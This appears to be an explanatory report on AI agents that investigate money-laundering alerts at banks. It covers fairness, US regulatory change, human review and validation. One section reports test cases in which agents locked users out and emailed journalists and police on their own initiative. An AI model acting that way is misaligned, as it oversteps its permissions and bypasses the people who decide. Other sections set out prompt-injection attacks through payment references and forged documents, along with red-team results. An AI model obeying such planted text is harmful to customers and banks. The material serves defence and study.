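Estimating which group people belong to can badly distort the measured gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two groups of 100 loan applicants. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poor neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst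 who assigned everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would conclude that the lender approved all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups. Someone from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives exactly the right answer in this example, but it works only if the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. If a bank's agent is harsher on members of group B than on their neighbours, the method counts part of that harm as group A's and understates the gap. It is therefore least reliable for the direct effect, which most people would call discrimination.

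These estimates are also of little use for the groups that complain most. Black and colleagues found that firms have established methods for estimating race but not most other characteristics, such as national origin.

Banks can test whether an agent suspects some groups more than others by changing the names in test files and running the agent again, which requires no data on real customers' groups. They should use single files with realistic names in Latin letters, and check how the agent describes each payment as well as what it decides. Both false alerts and missed matches can affect the same group. For example, name-matching software that raises false alerts on common Arabic names may still miss sanctioned people whose Arabic names have Turkish spellings.

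### The legal position in the US

Federal regulators have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The bank regulator OCC took it out of its fair lending handbook the same year (Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

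Disparate treatment remains illegal under the new rule, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. The rule changes the CFPB's regulation, but Congress has not changed the act. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact, so a lender could still lose a private lawsuit.

At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in the earlier one did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the other on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

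California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are moving the other way by keeping strict rules against discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed had the same worry, and their firms often kept race data from the staff who build models.

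Even before these changes, the federal lending law would have protected people only imperfectly against unequal suspicion, because it covers credit transactions. It could apply if a bank refused someone a loan because of an agent's report, but whether it covers an alert on an ordinary current account is much less clear. An international student with no loan would therefore have had trouble using it to challenge a flag, whether the cause was their nationality or their parents' transfers.

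## How offenders can exploit an investigating agent

An agent can wrongly clear or flag a customer without anyone trying to fool it. Launderers have a strong reason to try, and there are four ways to do it:

- Evasion means behaving so that no alert arises, for example by keeping deposits small.
- Deception means giving the investigator false evidence, such as a forged invoice.
- Manipulation means placing text in the case that steers the model. With language models this is called prompt injection.
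- Framing means making an innocent person look guilty, either with false evidence or by steering the model.

Evasion, deception and framing are much older than language models. The US Congress outlawed structuring in 1986, and people have long been able to forge papers or send malicious tips to the police. Manipulation by text is new, because older monitoring rules can't follow instructions written in a payment reference. Language models have also made forgery cheaper.

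One way to distinguish deception from manipulation is to ask how a careful human investigator would react to the same document. A good forged invoice is deception and might fool them, but a hidden instruction to an AI system is manipulation and would only make them suspicious. Some documents do both. For example, a false note that appears to come from the bank's own compliance team is forged evidence, and a model may also treat it as an order.

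### Staying below the radar

Banks keep their alert thresholds secret so that launderers can't stay just below them. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested whether the thresholds had leaked at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They examined about 300,000 transactions from 2019, of two types with different thresholds. If launderers knew a threshold, there should be more transactions than normal just below it and fewer just above. They estimated the normal numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the transactions further from the threshold.

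They found no sign of a leak. When the bank later dropped one of the thresholds, transaction sizes did not detectably change. In simulations, though, the method reliably detected splitting only when launderers had split about 0.5 percent of all transactions. It often missed splitting at 0.1 percent, so a few well-informed launderers could have gone unnoticed.

Many launderers may make little effort to avoid detection. *Cleaning mafia cash* (Nazzari and Riccardi, 2024) reports that the few existing studies all found laundering to be less sophisticated than politicians and the media suggest. An agent that an expert can fool may still catch most of the offenders among a bank's customers.

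Tests against simulated launderers don't show how well a system would do against an expert launderer. In *AMLNet*, Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025) simulated launderers at three levels of sophistication, and their detector caught 97 percent of the laundering transactions. But the simulated launderers followed scripts and did not react to the detector, which was trained on data from the same simulation.

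*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector against a launderer who reacts to it. The detector is a graph neural network, which judges each payment partly by the payments around it, and the test used IBM's simulated bank data. The attacker could redirect their own criminal payments to other accounts in the criminal network, but could not change the amounts or alter anyone else's payments. The attacker also knew exactly how the detector worked, which makes this a worst case.

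The researchers measured detection with a score that combines precision and recall over all cut-offs. The score fell by up to a fifth when the attacker redirected up to half of the criminal payments, but by less than 5 percent when the attacker redirected at most one in twenty. Redirecting payments at random lowered it much less. Training the detector on data altered by such attacks removed most of the weakness and changed its score on ordinary data by at most 1.3 percentage points. Banks that use such detectors should probably train them this way, although nobody has shown that it works as well on real payments.

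### Forged evidence

A money launderer could answer a bank's questions with forged invoices. An agent that looks hard for innocent explanations is better for honest customers, but it also gives forgers more opportunities to deceive it.

AI has given forgers better tools. According to a government analysis cited by Thomson Reuters, criminals have used AI to open bank accounts with falsified documents, photographs and videos. Thomson Reuters also cites industry estimates that people opened as many as 3 percent of US bank accounts with synthetic identities. These identities are partly or wholly invented, and creating them does not require AI.

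A forged invoice can pass every check that compares the agent's report with the case file, because the forgery is in the file. The bank has to look for evidence that the customer does not control. When the invoice is from a seamstress abroad, for example, a website for her business proves little if the customer could have built it. An old entry in a company register is better evidence, and so are the customer's payments to her in earlier years. None of this is conclusive, and an honest seamstress who works from home may not appear in any register.

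### Where outsiders' words reach the agent

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material the agent will later read instead of talking to the agent directly. The model may follow these instructions even though the source of the material has no authority to direct the agent.

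An investigating agent reads a lot of material like this:

| Material | What an investigator can learn from it | Who can write in it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment references | What a payment was for | Whoever sends the payment, including strangers |
| Customers' answers | The customer's own explanation | The customer |
| Uploaded documents | Who someone is, or what they bought and sold | The customer, or whoever supplied the document |
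| Company websites | Whether a business exists and what it does | The owner, and sometimes anyone who leaves a comment |
| News | Past convictions and allegations | Journalists, and anyone who can publish something that looks like news |

The bank can't solve the problem by hiding all this from the agent, because the agent may need it to investigate. A chatbot that tells customers their balance doesn't need payment references, but a reference on Marta's wires might be the only clue that she was paying for costumes.

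Security researchers have shown that instructions placed in a payment can manipulate a bank's AI, though they tested a customer assistant, not an investigating agent. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent two cents to a test customer at the digital bank Bunq, with instructions in the payment reference. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a convincing but fraudulent request to log in again. The bank had filters against such attacks, but the text looked harmless by itself, according to Blue41, the security company that ran the test. Bunq has since fixed the problem. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar weakness at another bank, also fixed. It suggests that agents that analyse transactions could be targets too, but reports no test of this.

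A demonstration closer to financial crime used an uploaded document to manipulate an agent. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026) describes an agent that checks new customers' identity documents. Instructions hidden in a passport made the agent reveal other customers' records. The company then ran 2,600 automated tests on 13 models, but its account includes no success rates.

### How often prompt injection works

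*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through material such as emails and documents. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if an offender can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an offender who made ten would succeed at least once about 5 percent of the time against the strongest model and 59 percent of the time against the weakest. With a hundred attempts, the figure for the strongest model would rise to 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a launderer gets much less feedback than a competitor does. These models are also several generations old. The organisers have kept running new rounds,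 most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The competition's three settings were using tools, writing code and operating a computer, and none involved a laundering investigation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer in *FinVault*, which simulates 31 financial workplaces, including one for reviewing payments abroad and one for analysing suspicious transactions. They identified 107 weaknesses, such as approving a payment despite a sanctions match, and attacked each in eight ways. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something forbidden in the simulated system, not if it only said something wrong.

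Averaged over all the workplaces, 50 percent of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-Max and 6.7 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Eight other models fell in between. In the payment review, one attack got the agent to split a large transfer so that it would avoid a report. Social pretexts, such as giving the model a role to play, generally worked better than technical tricks, such as encoding the request.

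In *FinVault*, the attacks came in the user's request. This is a good model of a dishonest employee, or of a customer who can talk to the agent directly, but not of an instruction hidden in an invoice file. The results also can't be read as a failure rate for anti-money-laundering work, because the category labelled compliance and anti-money laundering includes tasks such as tax planning, while the suspicious-transaction task is listed under credit.

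Researchers have attacked financial-crime agents, but in these tests they did not hide instructions in the evidence on a money-laundering alert and measure how often the agent closed the alert. That experiment would be fairly easy to run, and banks would learn more from it than from any of the existing ones.

### Real attempts to steer a reviewer

There is no publicly documented case of an offender using prompt injection on a bank's investigating agent. The nearest cases come from other fields where people want a favourable assessment. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that some researchers hid instructions in their papers to get positive reviews from AI systems. Unit 42, a security research group, has observed an attempt to use prompt injection to get adverts past an AI reviewer.

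Hidden instructions are also appearing on ordinary websites, which an investigating agent might visit. Google and the security company Forcepoint found examples, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) reports that models complied with such text from live sites at most 8 percent of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text.

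The lack of known cases at banks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack would leave a closed alert with a plausible explanation, and a bank that discovered the attack would have little reason to publicise it.

### Framing an innocent customer

The Bunq test shows that a stranger can add text to somebody else's bank records for two cents, and could use this to frame that person. Suppose a competitor wants to hurt Marta's shop and sends her a small payment with a reference that hints at drugs. This is deception if the agent takes the hint as evidence, and manipulation if the reference instead contains instructions that make the agent write a damaging report. Marta has done nothing in either case, and she can't easily stop people from sending her money.

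Offenders may find it easier to frame an innocent customer than to get a guilty one cleared, because one unexplained payment can be enough to escalate a case. The agent's write-up might cite a real transaction in the victim's account, so checking the citations would not expose the framing.

Nobody has documented a case of an offender misleading a bank's investigating agent by planting false text in the files it reads. Banks can still guard against this cheaply by recording who wrote each piece of text in a file. For example, the reference on an incoming payment is the sender's claim about the customer, and the agent should not report it as something the customer said or did. Before relying on it, an investigator could check whether the customer had dealt with the sender before, or ask the customer about the payment.

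Launderers can also harm innocent people unintentionally. In the attack by Heijmans and colleagues, redirecting criminal payments could change the scores of honest customers' payments, because the detector uses neighbouring transactions to score each payment.

### When many banks use the same model

Offenders have much more reason to look for a scheme that an agent misses when many banks use the same agent. Suppose ten banks each have an agent that misses one laundering scheme in ten. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, a scheme tried at every bank will get past one of them on average, and rarely more than three. If all ten banks use the same agent, the average miss rate is the same, but one scheme in ten will get past every bank.

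An offender can test the agent by opening several accounts and seeing which ones stay open. This gives only a rough signal, because a bank may report an account without closing it, and the police may ask the bank to keep it open. The secrecy that prevents Marta from correcting a mistake also makes it harder for launderers to learn what got them reported.

Human teams and fixed rules are also predictable. Analysts at different banks study the same published warning signs. A rule gives the same answer every time, and bank employees can leak secret rules. Jensen and colleagues point to several cases in which employees helped criminals. Agents are less predictable in one way, because they sometimes reach different verdicts on the same file.

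It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that banks are giving up a varied and unpredictable system.

 

Offenders can pay to practise on a widely sold language model, which they can't do with a bank's analysts. The practice would be imperfect, because each bank gives its agent different instructions and data. Using different models at different banks would help only partly. In the prompt-injection competition, some attack strategies worked on several companies' models and on 21 of the 41 tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how far agents at different banks share blind spots, so the size of this risk is unknown.

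### Which defences help

Separating data from instructions is the most direct defence against prompt injection, and it reduces the risk a lot but does not remove it. The bank marks everything from outside as material to assess and trains or instructs the model never to obey it. Khodayari found that models complied less often when they received web pages with their structure intact, which helps show where a piece of text came from. Yang and colleagues think a clearer boundary between instructions and users' input partly explains why the Claude models did well. Forged instructions succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.5 percent against Qwen3-Max.

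Filters that look for malicious text are weaker. The best of the three filters that Yang and colleagues tested caught 61 percent of attacks but also flagged 30 percent of legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about one in 490 of the requests it flagged would be an attack.

Deterministic checks use ordinary software, so instructions to the model in an uploaded document can't change how they work. A program can add up Marta's deposits or compare a date of birth with a sanctions list, but it can't determine whether an invoice is genuine. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses counterfactual checks to test explanations, and these could also help detect such instructions. If deleting one trivial payment reference changes the model's decision from "close" to "escalate", somebody should read that reference for text meant to influence the model.

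Limited permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack. The agent in Trend Micro's demonstration leaked other customers' records, which an agent that can open only Marta's file couldn't do. But limited permissions can't prevent a bad recommendation, because making recommendations is the agent's job. It matters more that the agent can't close an account or dismiss a serious alert by itself.

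Corroboration is the only one of these defences that works against both forged evidence and framing, but it is also the most expensive. A bank could save it for cases where the decision depends on something the customer or a stranger wrote. It could also recheck a larger share of those cases, sometimes using a different model and sometimes an investigator who starts from the original documents. If the bank varies which cases it rechecks and how, an offender whose account survives learns less about what will work next time.

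## Whether human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

Most defences against a mistaken or manipulated agent end with a person checking its work. This is also common outside banking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But human review can involve very different tasks.

### Signing, reviewing and deciding

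Suppose an agent drafts a SAR on Marta, the costume-shop owner, and the bank won't file it until an employee approves.

- Someone who signs skims the draft and approves it. A program that approved every draft would give much the same results.
- Someone who reviews compares the draft with the evidence and can send it back. They start from the agent's conclusion and look for reasons to reject it.
- Someone who decides studies the evidence and forms their own view of Marta, which may be one the agent never proposed.

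A bank could test whether its reviewers really check the agent's drafts by slipping in some with known errors. Job titles and approval rates are not enough to tell, because an employee who approves 99 percent of drafts may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Whether the review is real also matters in law, since some protections depend on whether human intervention is meaningful.

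Software design can't ensure that reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. Naik and colleagues designed their report-drafting system so that investigators would edit its drafts, which they contrast with an "approve-and-go" approach. But an investigator with a long queue could still approve the drafts unchanged.

To do more than sign off on the agent's findings, a reviewer needs enough time, the original evidence, the authority to disagree, and feedback on their own errors. In Marta's case, the original evidence is her bank statements from earlier Octobers, not the agent's summary of them.

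Reviewers' authority to reject an agent's draft depends partly on how much effort rejecting it takes. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, the bank gives reviewers an incentive to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work.

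Pressure from colleagues also affects reviewers, and people may handle it worse than software does. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that, in simulated investment-fraud cases, people under pressure from keen investors held back warnings far more often than language models did. An employee whose manager wants to keep a profitable client faces similar pressure.

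### Two minutes for each draft

A reviewer who receives 200 drafts a day and has seven hours to read them can spend 2.1 minutes on each. Reading a 300-word draft takes about 75 seconds, which leaves roughly 50 seconds to check it. Nobody can open Marta's statements, find the ones from earlier Octobers and look up the person who received her wires in that time.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can handle 42 drafts a day and the bank needs five reviewers instead of one. That uses up much of the time the agent saved, so a bank that counts on large savings will tend to end up with reviewers who approve drafts without checking them properly.

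Human reviewers in courts also miss mistakes when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt case that the debtor hasn't contested. Trained law students took 14 minutes to apply the researchers' guidelines to a case. They reviewed 188 cases that the court had decided for the creditor and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment.

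### How often people miss the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it, following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. A reviewer at a bank makes the first error by approving a wrong escalation, and the second by failing to reopen an alert that the agent wrongly closed.

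The recent experiment most similar to reviewing an agent's drafts comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

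A SAR draft that has passed a citation checker is in much the same position as that code. The bank also can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had resolved the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair.

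Experts are better at rejecting wrong AI advice, at least on familiar work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people on easy identification tasks with wrong AI advice, and estimated that 18.2 percent of the general public would follow it but only 8.3 percent of US military cadets. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. AI advice also led them to correct 29 of their own errors. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

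*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found, across 13 studies, that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did something like their real job, and stronger when online workers did tasks in which they had no stake. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate how often bank investigators would accept a wrong draft. But they could also understate it, because few experiments have people read 200 drafts a day for months.

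### Whether explanations help

An investigating agent gives reasons, which might help reviewers spot its mistakes. The best test of this with professional fraud analysts predates agents. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had three analysts judge 500 real online purchases in each condition, about 15 percent of them fraudulent.

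In one study of fraud analysts, a risk score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds and raised accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, but the analysts still caught only about half the frauds. The researchers then added an explanation listing the six features that had affected the score most. This slowed decisions to between 58 and 67 seconds and did not improve them, but the analysts felt sure of 27 to 36 percent of their decisions, up from 24 percent. Explanations made of random features worked about as well as real ones. The study had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

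Language models explain their advice in prose instead of lists of features, and studies conflict on whether these explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow good advice more often but not reject bad advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve accuracy. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice on questions from the US law school admission test.

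In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared kinds of explanation by showing 125 people answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it.

| Experiment and explanation | Good advice accepted, without and with explanation | Bad advice rejected, without and with explanation |
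|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 46% → 42% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 46% → 53% |
| Law school admission questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

The two-sided version looks promising for SARs, because the draft on Marta would have to include the case for Halloween as the explanation as well as the case against her. But Palod and colleagues based each figure on only about 100 judgements, so differences of 4 or 7 points could be due to chance.

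The results may conflict because some explanations are easier for readers to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research finding that explanations reduce blind reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. The law school questions may fit this pattern, since everything needed to answer them is on the page.

Worledge and colleagues' trial is a closer match. They built an assistant that quotes the exact line in a court filing that supports each recommendation, and 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 26 percent. Students also caught most of its mistakes, though they had up to ten minutes for each case and an explicit checklist.

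Citations make it easy to check the parts of a suspicious activity report (SAR) that one document can confirm, such as Marta's $9,200 deposit. They don't help with the claim that "the bank found no reasonable explanation", because no document proves it and the reviewer would have to repeat the search. Links also help only if people open them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few do.

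Another remedy is to have the reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. However, the reviewer then has to decide the case rather than check the agent's conclusion, and needs time to do so.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

If 2 percent of the agent's drafts are wrong, the reviewer who reads 200 drafts a day sees four bad ones. Psychologists studying baggage scans and medical images have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

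*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but they did not get measurably worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, so the average may be too high, and looking for a knife in a scan is different from reading a case file. Still, the finding suggests that more skilled reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, and that an agent's remaining errors become harder to catch as it improves, because they are rarer.

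Feedback can make detection worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward reporting nothing when they learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because almost all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. A bank should therefore show reviewers the errors they missed rather than a daily score of 98 percent. Some experiments have improved detection by mixing in short bursts of cases with many targets. A reviewer could, for example, start the morning with 20 drafts, half of them faulty.

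Seeing the agent fail might make reviewers more alert only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. Planting errors to keep reviewers alert isn't certain to help, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

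### The alerts that nobody reviews

Many banks would assign their reviewers to escalated alerts, since those lead to reports. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, the agent escalated 2,448 alerts, including 1,998 on honest people. It closed another 18,032, including 50 on launderers. Perfect reviewers who saw only the escalated alerts would clear all 1,998 honest people but miss the 50 launderers whose alerts the agent had closed.

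This also skews what the bank learns, because the reviewers only correct the agent when it should have closed an alert. If the bank adjusts the agent to match these corrections, the agent will close more alerts and miss more launderers, while reviewers overturn fewer of its decisions.

Checking every closed alert at 2.1 minutes each would take one person about 90 working days, and one file in every 361 would involve a launderer. People do badly at searches for something this rare, so banks have to sample closed alerts instead.

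### A second agent as the checker

A second agent doesn't get tired, and it can reread all 18,032 closed alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first agent but its mistakes are unrelated, it catches 45 of the 50 missed launderers and also reopens the files of about 1,800 honest customers. It catches none of the launderers if both agents make the same mistakes.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue for using AI to check people's work. If their errors were unrelated, a human who misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI that misses 40 percent would together miss only 8 percent. This is a good argument for having the investigator work first and the agent look for what they overlooked. It doesn't apply when the human starts from the agent's draft, because their errors are then no longer independent.

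One agent's conclusion can influence another's in the same way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore all earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections. The bank could hide the first agent's conclusion until the second has reached its own, as with repeat reports on the same customer.

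An AI checker that writes fluently can also make a correct decision worse. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 uncertain cases from simulated payment data, each with a fraud score. The model disagreed with the score in eight cases and was wrong in six, each time clearing a real fraud with a coherent rationale. In one, it called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and then cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate one. The model could escalate cases but never did. The sample was small and the model, Llama 3.3 70B, is now old, but a bank could sensibly send such disagreements to a person.

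Adding agents can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a manager agent with eight coding agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no software could do both.

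With three Claude models, the teams' software caught sepsis patients at a rate 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. With two other models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they saw patients being missed, they were less likely to fix the fault because it lay outside their own part of the work. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap on the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anything, and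 have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

A bank that splits Marta's case among agents for statements, news searches and drafting could have the same problem. But the sepsis result should be applied to banking with care, because "safer" there meant treating more patients at a higher cost. An agent responsible for catching launderers might simply escalate more people, so it would also need to be responsible for wrongly flagged customers.

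### The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt

People often cite two government scandals as warnings about using automated systems to decide whom to suspect. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors, and non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they could not see why the model had scored them highly.

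An investigating agent would give that official several paragraphs of reasons, which is better if the official can check them but possibly worse if they are only persuasive. The comparison also fails because software caused only part of the harm. Human investigators pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay everything over small mistakes. Reviewing the scores more carefully would not have changed that reading.

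Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed human review of suspected welfare debts. The welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated any difference from the reported income as a likely debt unless the person proved otherwise.

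Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then correctly claimed benefits while out of work. Their average over the year would be $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would infer that they had hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some staff could see that the debts were wrong and told their managers, but they lacked the authority to stop the scheme, and it continued.

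Robodebt used a bad formula that made the same error every time, not a language model or machine learning. An agent's errors vary from case to case, so they are harder to find by looking for a pattern. The victims in both countries also received letters, and their complaints eventually exposed the failures. Because SARs are secret, a bank's reviewers have to catch such errors themselves.

### Agents that report on their own initiative

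Human reviewers can't stop a mistaken report if the agent contacts the police or a newspaper without asking anyone, which agents have done in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes scenarios in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, command-line access, and instructions such as "take initiative". It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents contact authorities or the media in such situations.

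*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of whistleblowing varied widely between families of models. The rate rose substantially when a model was told to act morally, and fell when it was given a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow. The scenarios were staged, so the results don't show how often a bank's agent would whistleblow in ordinary work. They do suggest that a bank should avoid vague instructions to fight crime by any means.

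An agent would clearly breach the secrecy rules if it emailed a journalist about Marta's SAR or asked her accountant about it. Emailing the police is less clearly a breach in the US, where banks may share SARs with law enforcement, but the agent could pick the wrong address or an official with no right to the information. It would also bypass the people who decide whether to file. Since launderers are rare, direct reports would probably accuse mostly innocent people.

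The case for letting the agent report outside the bank is strongest when the bank itself is the wrongdoer. If a manager ordered a human investigator to close every alert on a rich client who was plainly laundering money, the investigator might rightly go to the regulator. But an agent that sees only part of the file may mistake a lawful instruction for a cover-up, for example when the police have asked the bank to keep an account open. It would be safer to block the agent from sending messages outside the bank and let it report to a senior compliance officer or internal auditor whom the manager can't overrule.

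## How to validate an agent when guilt is rarely known

In validation, people independent of a system's builders test whether it is fit for its stated use. Marta's bank might want to know, for example, whether its agent can safely close cash alerts on small shops without anyone reading them. Banks and vendors often point to other evidence that doesn't answer such a question.

A vendor's benchmark tests models on the vendor's cases, but a bank's agent works with the bank's own instructions, customers and data. Benchmarks also tend to be small. An agent that passed all 79 cases in the test that Randall reports could still fail up to 3.7 percent of similar cases.

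Quality control reviews finished work, for example by checking whether the note on Marta's alert follows the bank's template. *The Bretton Ledger*, Bretton AI's log of product changes, describes AI that fills in quality-control scorecards for cases the company's own agents handled. This may save reviewers time, but it isn't an independent check.

An audit trail records what the agent did, but missing entries can go undetected. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted some or all of the agents' tool calls from the records of 48 runs of simple tasks. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, and a format check accepted even the empty ones. Only a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed every deletion. Even a complete audit trail would not show whether the agent was right to close an alert.

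A bank can easily make validation look independent when it isn't. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank, a regulator found in 2008 that the bank had not properly validated its monitoring software. By 2010 an employee had validated it, but that employee's main job was working on the software. The software's manager wrote later validations and asked a colleague to review them.

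### The missing answer key

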